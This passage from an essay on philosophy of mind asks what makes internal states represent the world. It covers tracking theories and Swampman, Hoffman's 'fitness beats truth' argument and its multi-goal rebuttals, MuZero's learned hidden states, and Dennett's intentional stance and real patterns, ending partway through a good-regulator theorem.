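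Some structural correspondence can nearly always be found, so Shea counts only one that the system exploits. The rat's processing has to be sensitive to which cells fire together, and the match between cells firing together and places being close together has to explain how the rat finds its way. Many other relations among the cells also match something, but the rat doesn't use them. Shea treats correlations the same way, so on his account content comes from whichever correlation or correspondence explains how the system came to perform its task reliably. This suggests that the frog's representation is about food. He doesn't require a separate consumer, partly because brains, with their feedback loops and short cuts, rarely seem to contain one.

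Robert Cummins separates the content of a representation from its target, which is what the system is using it to represent on a given occasion. A system can therefore err by applying a representation to a target it doesn't fit, as when a rat uses a perfect map of one maze to navigate another.

### A frog with no ancestors

Suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact copy of a frog. The copy snaps at flies and digests them. On Millikan's and Neander's theories, its copy of *S* means nothing, because the new frog has no ancestors and so none of its parts has a function. Donald Davidson told the story in 1987 about a copy of himself, Swampman. Swampman would talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference, but on these theories he would have no beliefs.

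Dretske tried to weaken the intuition that Swampman, a perfect copy of a person formed by chance, must have beliefs. He imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level in the "tank". Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't broken, even though it may seem to be. The trouble with applying this to Swampman is that he may be conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he sees something red, and that looks like a state with content. Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions can't settle the matter. A liquid could look and taste like water but not be water, because it wasn't H₂O. Having beliefs may likewise depend on a hidden fact, in this case about history.

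Shea's more useful response is that the swamp frog has neither succeeded nor failed at anything at the moment of its creation, so there is nothing for content to explain. But once it starts catching flies, some of its behaviour keeps it alive, and it may learn from the results. On this view a state needs some history to mean anything, but that history need not be evolutionary, which is also why the question can arise for a trained language model. The view also implies that someone who had lived in the simulator from birth would have learned to deal with projectors, so it is no longer clear that their thought of "fire" would be about fires, or that it would be false.

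### What a representation has to do

All these theories explain what gives a state its content. In *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey argues that this is only half of the problem, because a theory must also explain what makes a state work *as* a representation. A compass works as one because a person reads it, but there is no such person inside a frog. Ramsey calls the task of explaining this role in mechanical terms the job description challenge. If a biologist claims that an organ contains a pump, but explains the pumping as absorbing a chemical, the biologist has described a sponge instead. Ramsey thinks that many so-called representations are similarly mislabelled and are only causal relays, parts that one thing sets off and that set off another.

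*S* looks very much like a relay. The current in the wire between a doorbell's button and its bell also varies with visitors, and an electrician put the wire there for that reason, but we can explain the ringing without saying that the wire represents anyone. Likewise, "*S* is a switch between the eye and the tongue" explains the snap as well as "*S* represents a fly" does. William Ramsey thinks that Dretske's account reduces representation to this kind of relay. He objects that Millikan, by contrast, leaves it unclear what it is for one part of a brain to "consume" a representation, and that she comes close to counting a rush of adrenalin as a representation.

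He thinks maps and models do meet the challenge, because a system can use one part of itself as a stand-in for something else. It is hard to explain how a rat works out a new route without mentioning that its map is like the maze. Artiga (2026) examines this general position under the name "structuralism". On this view, something is a central case of representation if a system exploits its structural correspondence to something else, and this use distinguishes it from detectors such as *S*.

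A defender of detectors can point out that the switch description explains why the tongue moves but not why moving it feeds the frog. One could explain that by adding that small dark specks in ponds are often food. The word "represents" seems to add a standard by which snapping at a pellet counts as a mistake, and the theories above differ on what that standard is. On observer-relative accounts of belief, there may be no further fact to find. So the frog is a weak example of a representation, and tracking theorists probably shouldn't rest their case on it.

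### Emergencies, sums and the word "if"

A passenger on the Underground has many internal states that nothing in the carriage directly causes. Some are intermediate results, which are often easier to explain than they seem. In Shea's toy vehicle, the component that registers 7 has no sensor of its own, but the vehicle stops in the right place because that component varies with the distance to the power source. Other intermediate states, such as a program counter, have no such role, and we can explain what they contribute without mentioning anything outside the system.

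Many theorists apply their theory only to simple representations and let an agent define other categories by combining those. "Bachelor" might combine "male", "adult" and "not married", and "unicorn" might combine a horse and a horn, which explains how people can think about something that has never caused anything. Kowalski's 2006 definition of an emergency is a list of cases joined by "or". A list like that was a problem in the frog example, but here it is the correct answer. Fodor and Ernest Lepore doubted that many human concepts work like this, because they thought there was no principled way to separate what belongs to a concept's definition from what people merely believe about it. In a logic program, one can at least point to the clauses that conclude "there is an emergency".

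Millikan's theory allows a bolder answer, that Kowalski's favourite construct, "emergency", could correspond to something. In one of her examples, a beaver slaps its tail on the water and other beavers dive for cover. The slap means danger, although danger has no particular look and beavers may slap for many reasons. The passenger's internal state of "emergency" could work in the same way. The passenger's calls for help have succeeded when there was trouble that other people could do something about, and on Millikan's theory the state would represent that condition. On Neander's theory, it would not correspond to trouble directly, because nobody's senses respond to trouble as such, and the passenger would have to build the concept out of others.

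A consistent mistake is harder for tracking theories to explain. Angela Mendelovici describes a state that means "intrinsically heavy", a property that nothing has. The same objects trigger the state every time, so it tracks their weight on Earth. But someone who relies on it may conclude that a rock would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. That inference makes sense only if the state means "intrinsically heavy", whereas tracking theories tend to imply that it means weight on Earth.

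Logical words are a problem for causal theories because negation and addition cannot cause a brain state. Causal theorists usually respond that their conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, so "not" and "plus" can get their meaning in another way, perhaps from the inferences people make with them. *The Many Problems of Representation* compares this to a calculator, where one could work out from the wiring alone which state stands for 3. Shea thinks that theories based on inference have had little success in general, except perhaps for logical words.

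"If" matters most for Kowalski's agents because every clause contains one. Mellor and Bradley, who write in Frank Ramsey's tradition, connect conditionals with dispositions to infer one thing from another. A good disposition won't lead from a true belief to a false one. No object or event has to correspond to the "if", which agrees with Kowalski's claim that links between clauses need not match anything. But whether a disposition is good still depends on the facts. A passenger who infers smoke from fire will form false beliefs if the fires on that line burn without smoke. The step from fire to emergency can go wrong in that way only if there is more to being an emergency than being on the list.

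So a tracking theorist has no reason to demand an external counterpart for every internal state. Some states must have one, because explaining each state's meaning by other states only postpones the question. For the rest, the theorist can ask whether the agent's success depends on the state matching some condition outside the agent. This is true of "fire", even when the passenger only infers the fire, and of the passenger's estimate of how often smoke comes from fires, which was hard to explain on the interface view. It isn't true of "not" or of a program counter. "Emergency" represents something external if fires, attacks, illnesses and accidents share a feature that makes calling for help worthwhile, but it is an organisational construct if the railway company just drew up a list.

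## The view that useful representations can misdescribe the world

Tracking theories explain an agent's success by a match between its internal states and the world. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks evolution gives us little reason to expect such a match. Perceptions affect an animal's survival only through what it does, so natural selection favours perceptions that lead to useful actions, whether or not they are accurate. According to his interface theory of perception, useful perceptions are so often inaccurate that even space, time and physical objects are probably features of our perception and not of the world itself.

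*The interface theory of perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, 2015) compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files can appear in the same folder on the screen while their contents are stored far apart on the hard drive, and the desktop is useful partly because it hides this. Kowalski used "interface" for the observations and actions that have to match the world, but Hoffman denies that even the observations have to match it.

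Hoffman's view that a snake is only an icon does not imply that it is safe to pick up. He argues in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) that we must take our perceptions seriously but not literally. In the same way, someone who drags the wrong icon to a computer's bin can lose a month's work.

### One goal and two percepts

Suppose a frog is looking for a pond to lay eggs in. A pond holds from 0 to 9 units of water, and all ten amounts are equally common. Shallow ponds dry out and deep ones contain fish, so the eggs do best somewhere in between.

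| Amount of water | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for eggs | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The frog has only two percepts, so it has to group different amounts of water together. If one percept covers 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9, the mean payoff is 3.8 for both, and the percepts are useless for choosing a pond. If one covers 3 to 6 and the other covers everything else, the mean payoffs are 7.5 and 1.33. A frog with the second division will do much better, although a puddle and a lake look the same to it.

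The second division doesn't share the structure of the amounts, because it doesn't preserve their order, and in Hoffman's simulations that is enough to make it untruthful. But it matches the world very well by the standard of covariation. The first percept occurs exactly when the pond contains 3 to 6 units, so a frog that has it could rule out six of the ten amounts. As with the thermostat, whether the other percept is ever false depends on what it means. If it means "little water", it is false at every deep pond, but the frog loses nothing by the mistake.

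### What "fitness beats truth" proves

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turned the case for interface theory into a theorem. They assume a set of world states, a finite set of percepts, and a possibly noisy perceptual map from states to percepts. Each state has a prior probability and a fitness payoff. An organism must choose one of several territories it perceives. Two competing strategies use the same perceptual map, prior probabilities and payoffs.

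The "Truth" strategy finds the single most probable state for each percept, looks up the payoff of that state, and chooses the percept with the best result. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages over all the states that might lie behind a percept. With *f*(*w*) for the payoff of state *w*, it chooses the percept *x* with the highest

*F*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*w*) *P*(*w* | *x*), summed over all states *w*.

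Their example has three foods and two percepts. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each food given the organism's percept.

| Food | Payoff | Prior probability | Probability given percept 1 | Probability given percept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/7 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 3/7 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/7 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

Percept 1 most probably comes from food B and percept 2 from food C. B is slightly better than C, so the Truth strategy chooses percept 1 and gets 5 on average. The Fitness-only strategy chooses percept 2 and gets 6.6 on average, because percept 2 is much more likely than percept 1 to come from food A.

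The general proof is short. Fitness-only chooses the percept with the highest average payoff by definition, so Truth can never have a better first choice. It can only draw level by favouring the same percept. With *n* percepts, Prakash and colleagues count *n* ways for the strategies to agree and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways to pair percepts, which gives a probability of agreement of 2/(*n* − 1). Over all possible payoffs and priors, they conclude, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, and so drives it to extinction in a large population, is at least

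1 − 2/(*n* − 1) = (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1).

That is one third for 4 percepts and 98% for 101.

The counting step treats the two strategies' favourites as independent, but both depend on the same payoffs. When similar states have similar payoffs, as similar amounts of water do, the payoff of the most probable state is a fair guide to the average payoff, so the strategies should agree more often than the count implies.

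A more serious problem is that "Truth" in the theorem is a rule for making choices, and it ignores every possibility except the most likely one. Someone who never insures their house because a fire is unlikely in any given year is following this rule, but their beliefs about fires may be as accurate as those of a neighbour who buys insurance. The formula for Fitness-only also contains the full set of probabilities, which is more information about the world than a single best guess. An organism need not calculate any of this, since evolution could attach an average payoff to each percept. So the theorem gives a good reason not to act on a best guess alone, but it doesn't show that accurate percepts lose to inaccurate ones, because both strategies have the same percepts.

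### What a second goal changes

Now suppose the frog also hides from herons in ponds, and the payoff for hiding equals the amount of water. The division into low and high, which was useless for laying eggs, now gives mean payoffs of 2 and 7. The division into middle and rest gives a mean payoff of 4.5 for both groups, so a frog with perfect percepts for laying eggs can't tell a good hiding place from a bad one.

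We can compare divisions by having the frog choose between two ponds picked at random, with each goal coming up half the time. The frog knows which goal it has, but its percepts are the same under either goal.

| How the frog divides the amounts | Mean payoff for eggs | Mean payoff for hiding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 and 5–9 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.78 |
| 3–6 and the rest | 5.28 | 4.50 | 4.89 |
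| 0–2 and 3–9 | 4.54 | 5.55 | 5.05 |
| 0–2, 3–6 and 7–9 | 5.28 | 5.97 | 5.63 |

With a third percept, the frog can do as well for eggs as before and better for hiding than with either of the first two divisions, and its percepts are in the right order. But even a frog limited to two percepts should now preserve order. Of the 511 ways to divide ten amounts into two groups, the best for this pair of goals are 0–2 against 3–9 and its mirror image, 0–6 against 7–9.

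Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, found the same effect in simulated evolution. Their agents perceived each of eleven amounts of a resource as either red or green, with the colours initially assigned at random for each agent. In each of 100 rounds per generation, an agent faced between two and eleven resources, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff for its current goal, and took a resource of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs tended to have more offspring, which inherited their colours with occasional mutations.

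The researchers counted an assignment as veridical, or truthful, if one colour covered all the smaller amounts and the other all the larger ones. Only about 1% of the possible assignments qualify. They excluded goals for which more is always better or always worse, because those trivially favour assignments that preserve order. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of goals.

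| Number of goals | Simulations in which a veridical assignment became the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

How different the goals are matters more than how many there are, so truthful perception does not require 2,000 of them. In a second set of simulations with only two goals, Berke and colleagues varied the overlap between the payoff curves. Perception ended up truthful in about 10% of simulations when the curves were nearly identical, in 91% when about half of the area overlapped, and in all of them when about a tenth overlapped.

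This argument depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. If ponds looked different to a frog with eggs to lay and a frog in danger, each goal could have its own interface. Berke and colleagues think human perception does not change with the goal in this way, and they point to visual illusions, such as two equal lines that still look unequal after one has measured them. They acknowledge that psychologists still dispute the general claim, and they make their argument conditional on it. They also allow that an animal with very few goals, perhaps a dung beetle, may well have the kind of perception Hoffman describes.

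Manolo Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019) gives a counterexample that doesn't require an agent to have many goals. The paper first rebuilds Hoffman's model, in which one part of an agent detects a value between 0 and 1 and sends one of four signals to another part, which chooses a resource. With a single payoff curve that peaks in the middle, the best order-preserving signals earn 0.48 and the best interface signals earn 0.67. The paper then considers bark beetles, which choose a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. In the paper's model, the best strength of smell is 0.2 on a dark tree and 0.8 on a light one. The part of the beetle that detects smell has no information about the bark's colour, so it can't determine how good the tree is. The beetle does best when this part signals how strong the smell is and a later stage, which has both pieces of information,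 makes the decision.

| Signals | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Interface, following the payoffs for light bark only | 0.40 |
| Interface, following both sets of payoffs at once | 0.44 |
| Order-preserving, with a choice that depends on the bark | 0.66 |

Order-preserving signals do better once the two peaks are more than about one standard deviation apart. The comparison slightly favours them, because the choice depends on the bark only in the last row. Berke and colleagues' simulations don't have this weakness, because every agent in them knows its current goal.

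Martínez thinks Hoffman's model suits animals that respond to a cue in only one way. Hoffman's example is an Australian jewel beetle whose females are shiny and brown. A male's only response to perceiving something shiny and brown is to try to mate with it, so males also try to mate with a type of shiny brown beer bottle.

### Hoffman's answers and the theory's own evidence

Hoffman and Manish Singh considered the possibility of several goals in 2012. According to Berke and colleagues, the pair saw "no principled reason why" more goals should lead to truthful perception, but left the question open until someone had modelled it in detail. The two-goal simulations now provide such a reason, at least for simple worlds.

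Prakash and colleagues answer a related objection, that real payoffs change over time. They reply that both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment, so Fitness-only still has the advantage. This is correct, but it doesn't conflict with Berke and colleagues' simulations. Their agents all choose the colour with the higher expected payoff, so they are all Fitness-only agents in the theorem's sense. They still evolved truthful percepts, because those were the most useful percepts for a Fitness-only agent with many goals.

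Berke and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they conclude that humans "perceive the world as it is", because evolution in their simulations produced only a division of eleven amounts into small and large. Such simulations cannot test Hoffman's boldest claim, that space and time belong only to our interface, because the programmers on both sides put an ordered quantity into the simulated world before evolution began.

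That claim also raises a problem about evidence. Biologists learned about natural selection by looking at fossils, finches and beetles, and someone had to see a beer bottle to know that the beetle was making a mistake. If perception reveals nothing about the real structure of the world, it is hard to see why anyone should believe the biology that led Hoffman to his conclusion. Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* goes further, arguing that the theory contradicts itself and ends in solipsism, the position that one can know only one's own mind.

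Hoffman replies that he needs only an abstract version of Darwin's theory, sometimes known as universal Darwinism, which applies to anything that makes varied copies of itself and doesn't presuppose physical organisms. The objection doesn't affect the mathematics of the theorem, which holds whatever the world states are. One can also read the argument as a reductio, which assumes that perception is accurate and derives the opposite. The abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) has roughly this form, because it starts from the assumption that perception involves inference to states of the objective world. But the reductio works only if accurate perception and evolution together imply inaccurate perception, and the two-goal results show that they often don't. To claim that human payoffs make the implication hold, Hoffman needs facts about human history, and those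 come from observation.

### Hidden states trained only for planning

Engineers can build an agent whose internal states only have to be useful, and then look inside it. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, plans its moves in Go, chess and shogi with a simulator that contains the rules. Its successor, MuZero, has to learn a substitute for the simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions that they trained together:

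*s*⁰ = *h*(observations so far)

(reward, *s*ᵏ) = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, action)

(policy, value) = *f*(*s*ᵏ)

The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The program can repeat this step to look several moves ahead. The third takes a hidden state and predicts which actions a search would favour (the policy) and the total reward that will follow (the value). Over five imagined steps, training compares the predicted rewards, policies and values with what actually happened and with the results of the program's own search, but it never compares a hidden state with the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent is free to invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning.

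MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games. In Go, it planned as well as a program with a perfect simulator, even when planning for ten seconds instead of the roughly 0.1 seconds used in training.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when a model of this kind is good enough. Planning programs repeatedly estimate how good a state *s* is from the reward they expect next and the value *v* of the state after that. For a policy π, the estimate is

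*T*π *v*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + γ *v*(*S*′)],

where *A* is the action that π selects, *r* is the reward, *S*′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, relative to a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they give the same estimate for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose that after rain one of the frog's ponds contains 3 units of water half the time and 6 units the other half. A model that always predicts 3 is wrong about the pond, but it gives the correct expected payoff for eggs, which is 6. For hiding, it gives 3 instead of the correct 4.5. The model is therefore value equivalent to the truth for eggs but not for hiding.

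Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of adequate models can only shrink as one adds policies and value functions. Once all policies and value functions are included, only the true model remains, provided it was among the candidates. They also show that, for ten states and one action, an adequate model can vary in at most 100 − 10*k* independent ways, where *k* is the number of value functions that are not combinations of one another. Two such value functions can leave up to 80, and ten leave none. A second goal was enough to put the frog's percepts in order, but determining a whole model takes far more value functions. These results concern which models would suffice, whereas theorems about general competence concern what a capable agent must have learned.

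MuZero's model doesn't fully meet even the weaker standard. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) refined the definition so that a model only has to give the right long-run value for each policy, and connected a simplified form of MuZero's training to that goal. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 agents on two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. They found that the model predicted reward less accurately as the policy being evaluated moved further from the agent's own. MuZero still works because its search favours actions that its policy already makes likely, and the model's predictions are most accurate for those actions.

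*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) also examined the hidden states themselves, using MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. In a plot of the car's position and speed, high-value and low-value states often lie side by side. In MuZero's hidden space they are further apart, and states a few steps from each other cluster together. This is quite close to an interface in Hoffman's sense, since the arrangement follows what matters for reaching the goal.

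Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. For Go and Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row, the decoded boards were accurate at first and became blurry about twenty moves ahead. The Atari pictures were worse. Ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred, and the ball in Breakout was often missing, though the agent still played well. The agent may still have represented the ball, since a ball covers very few pixels and leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error.

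A better example comes from Gomoku, where MuZero's search sometimes continues past the end of the game. For example, it includes White completing a row of five after Black has already won. The decoder produces only a blur for such positions, yet the predicted values stay accurate for about ten moves beyond the end. These hidden states correspond to no possible position, but they still correctly encode who won. Errors elsewhere often cancel out when the search averages over many positions, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman the agent played worse once it searched through thousands of imagined continuations.

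Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with MuZero, which encouraged the hidden states to be decodable, so plain MuZero may retain less of the observation. Newer systems often add a training objective with a similar effect. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) describes several that also train the model to predict how the network will encode the next observation. This helps early in training, when the value estimates are still poor and provide little information about how the environment changes.

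Whether a hidden state can be decoded is a poor guide to how useful it is. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that states for prediction and states for decisions need different tests because they compress different information. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) reports results for world models that plan how to push a T-shaped block into place. Probes, simple models trained to read a quantity off a network's internal activity, recovered about 90% of the variation in the true state from each of four models, yet those models' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. In a fifth model, whose hidden states had collapsed, the probe did worse than guessing the average and the success rate was 2%. A planner may well need hidden states that preserve the block's position, but the best and worst of the four working models preserved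 it equally well, so their success rates must have differed because of how the rest of the system could use it.

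## The view that beliefs are an observer's description of an agent

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that a believer is any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably, across many situations, by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He thought we can therefore often tell whether an agent has beliefs without examining its internals. On this view, a belief is part of a good description of the whole agent, and the agent need not contain a separate state that corresponds to it. A trained planner, for example, could have a belief about a block's position even if an engineer could not find that position in its hidden states.

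### Predicting without looking inside

Someone could use the physics of an alarm clock's parts to predict when it will ring, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. It is usually easier to take the design stance, which means assuming that the clock will do what its designer intended and looking at where the alarm hand points. This method fails if the clock isn't working as designed. A chess program may be too complicated for either method, so its opponent takes the intentional stance and asks what a good player would do in its position.

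To use Dennett's intentional stance, an observer works out what a system ought to believe, given its surroundings and history, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that the system will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Dennett's main rule is to attribute to the system a belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion. He suggests that the rule covers more than nine tenths of a person's beliefs.

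On this view, an agent's beliefs are mostly true, and so match the world, largely because of how observers assign them. Tracking theorists explain the match by a relation between each internal state and its object. Dennett argues instead that evolution built creatures that tend to believe what they ought to, which is why assigning them those beliefs predicts their behaviour well.

Dennett does not count a lectern as a believer, even though we could predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants to stay where it is, because this supposition predicts nothing we didn't already know. With a chess program or a person, attributing beliefs and desires (the intentional stance) is often the only practical way to predict behaviour.

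If beliefs are an observer's description of an agent, whether the agent has them could depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every particle on Earth without mentioning beliefs. A human competing with one of them overhears Mrs Gardner's telephone call and learns that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by tracing an enormous number of physical events, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. Dennett thinks a Martian who saw only particles would miss something objective, because many other sequences of movements would have ended with the same car, guest and bottle. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

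### A construct in the describer's head

A passenger on the Underground might have compiled everything she knows about emergencies into separate rules for fires, attacks, illnesses and accidents. She would then have no internal state connecting these cases, unlike the agent in Kowalski's example, who has the construct "emergency". An observer might still say that she thinks there is an emergency, and predict that she will look for the alarm. This belief is a construct in a different sense from Kowalski's, because it organises the observer's thoughts about the agent rather than the agent's own thoughts.

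Dennett took his account of such items from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 distinguished abstracta from illata. Peijnenburg (1999), in *Are There Mental Entities?*, explains the difference by how statements about each can be translated. "The species of wallabies has its home in Australia" means only that all wallabies descend from ancestors that lived in Australia. The species is an **abstractum**, and a statement about it is equivalent to statements about its members. For illata, Reichenbach imagined birds that each cast one shadow on the ground and another on an upright screen. From the two shadows we can infer a bird and its position, but only with some probability, since something else might have made them. The bird is an **illatum**, an inferred thing, and a statement about it goes beyond any statement about shadows.

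The passenger's own thoughts divide in much the same way. She infers a fire from smoke and could be wrong, so fire is an illatum. If an emergency is just a fire, an attack, an illness or an accident, it is an abstractum.

Dennett's favourite abstractum is the centre of gravity. His example in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* is a water jug, whose centre of gravity has a position but no mass or colour. Sticking chewing gum to the handle shifts the centre of gravity, which need not pass through the points in between. There may be facts about an atom that nobody will ever discover, but a centre of gravity has only the properties that physical theory gives it. Someone who wonders whether centres of gravity might be neutrinos has misunderstood what they are.

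Beliefs fit this model imperfectly. When we say that a man believes his train leaves at nine, we summarise what he is likely to do, but most of us also expect something in his head to explain his behaviour. Peijnenburg reports that Dennett placed ordinary beliefs somewhere between abstracta and illata. In 1987 Dennett proposed splitting the subject into an abstract theory of belief and a separate science of the machinery. Peijnenburg objects that this discards what is interesting about beliefs, and prefers Reichenbach's own view, on which a belief is an abstractum composed partly of illata. Dennett's division does let us judge a description of behaviour before we know how the brain produces that behaviour.

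### What makes a pattern real

A description can be an observer's construct and still be better or worse than another. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives an exact test for simple cases. He considers a frame of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, forming five black bars. Reporting every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the dots that don't fit them is usually shorter. On his definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot report, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

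Suppose that the printer flips each dot with probability *p*. Information theory gives the least number of bits that the exceptions will take on average:

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)].

This is about 73 bits if *p* is 1% and 730 bits if *p* is 25%. If *p* is 50%, it is the full 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, shows how much calculation such a description can save. It consists of a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. One group of five cells, the glider, moves diagonally across the grid, although no individual cell moves. Gliders and other groups could in principle form a computer that plays chess. We could predict the whole grid exactly by applying the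 rule to every cell. Someone who knew that the grid was playing chess could work out its likely next move in their head, but they might be wrong if the program played badly or a stray glider damaged it.

Dennett says the same about people, disagreeing with Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs would turn out to be sentence-like structures in the brain. A clear pattern in behaviour need not come from an equally clear pattern inside. Dennett produced a second set of frames by scattering dots around five centres and then repeatedly letting the dots in a small random window take the majority colour. Sharp-edged bars appeared, though nothing in the process specified bars. He and Paul Churchland suspect that language has a similar effect on beliefs. Because words are discrete, putting vague dispositions into a sentence makes them look sharper. This leaves open whether Fodor was right about the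 brain. In 1981 Dennett expected some loose version of Fodor's theory to succeed, but he regarded it as a separate empirical claim.

Two good descriptions can also conflict. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones both predict what a woman, Ella, will do. Each does much better than chance, treats some failures as noise, and cannot improve by studying the other's successes. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right about that, Jones may do better on other predictions, and Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which set of beliefs was really hers. This is hard to accept in a case of suicide, where most people would suppose that Ella either had the intention or did not. But it does not follow that any description will do. Astrologers also find patterns in people's lives, but Dennett remarks that nobody has grown rich by betting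 on those patterns.

### The self as the main character

Dennett treats the self the same way. He considers it an abstract object that we use to organise what a person says and does, much as a physicist uses a centre of gravity to organise the behaviour of a chair. He calls the self a centre of narrative gravity because the pattern in those words and actions is a life story, which the person helps to tell.

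Dennett's main example is a robot that writes novels. It has wheels and a camera, and its novel begins "Call me Gilbert." If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert is soon hit with one in the story. If the robot gets locked in a cupboard, it calls for help, and whoever lets it out receives a thank-you note from Gilbert. Dennett stipulates that the robot is not conscious and doesn't know that it is inventing anyone, so the novel has a main character but no self created him. Looking for Gilbert among the robot's circuits would be a mistake, and Dennett thinks looking for the self in some part of the brain would be the same mistake.

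Fictional characters are also incomplete. Whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade has no answer, because nothing in the stories settles it. Dennett thinks selves have similar gaps, which people fill as they go along, as a novelist does by writing a new book about an old character.

Philosophers who think the self is real usually mean something other than the life story. Animalists such as Eric Olson hold that each of us is a human animal, which is a concrete thing. The phenomenologist Dan Zahavi argues that every experience already belongs to someone before anyone tells a story about it. Toothache seems to support him, since the person it hurts may have no narrative about it. Dennett's robot doesn't help him here, because he has assumed that it feels nothing. His argument works better for the self as a character, with a past and a personality, than for the self as the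 subject of a pain.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain algorithms and AI safety, has recently given a more mechanical account. He thinks the cortex runs a learning algorithm that builds a model to predict its inputs. Some of what it has to predict happens in the brain itself, so the model comes to include a model of the self. In its common form, this "intuitive self-model" contains an inner agent that decides what to think and do. Byrnes does not think the brain contains anything that works as this agent seems to. But the model is a physical part of the brain, and one can ask how the brain learned it and what it gets wrong. The self is a construct in both senses here, because it organises an agent's thoughts and also helps an observer describe that agent, and the agent and the observer are the same.

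### A theorem about successful regulators

Dennett's arguments rely on examples. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a general result in the same spirit. If an agent keeps something within bounds, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. They were partly responding to Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

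The agent has a set *X* of internal states, and the environment has a set *Y*. In state *x* the agent performs the action *r*(*x*). The environment then moves from *y* to a new state *y*′ and sends back a sensor value *s*:

(*y*′, *s*) = *e*(*y*, *r*(*x*)).

Finally, the agent moves to the state *u*(*x*, *s*). The observer chooses a good set *G* of pairs (*x*, *y*) that count as success. A **regulating set** *R* is a non-empty subset of *G* that is forward-closed, which means that if the current pair is in *R*, so is the next one. An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists, because if the starting pair is in *R*, the agent succeeds for ever.

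The two-state thermostat described earlier now controls a room that warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The sensor reads "low" at 18 degrees or below, "high" at 21 or above, and "middle" in between. As before, "low" turns the heating on, "high" turns it off, and "middle" changes nothing. The thermostat succeeds if it keeps the room between 18 and 21 degrees.

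| Internal state | Temperature | Next temperature | Sensor value | Next internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heating | 18 | 19 | middle | heating |
| heating | 19 | 20 | middle | heating |
| heating | 20 | 21 | high | off |
| off | 21 | 20 | middle | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | middle | off |
| off | 19 | 18 | low | heating |

These six pairs of state and temperature form a regulating set because each leads to another pair in the table. The pair (heating, 21) is in the good set but not in the regulating set, because the room would reach 22 degrees at the next step.

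An **interpretation map** ψ assigns to each internal state a set of environment states, the ones that the observer takes the agent to consider possible. To see whether a map is reasonable, suppose that a person knows only that the environment is in some set *B*. The person performs action *a* and receives *s*. The possibilities that remain are

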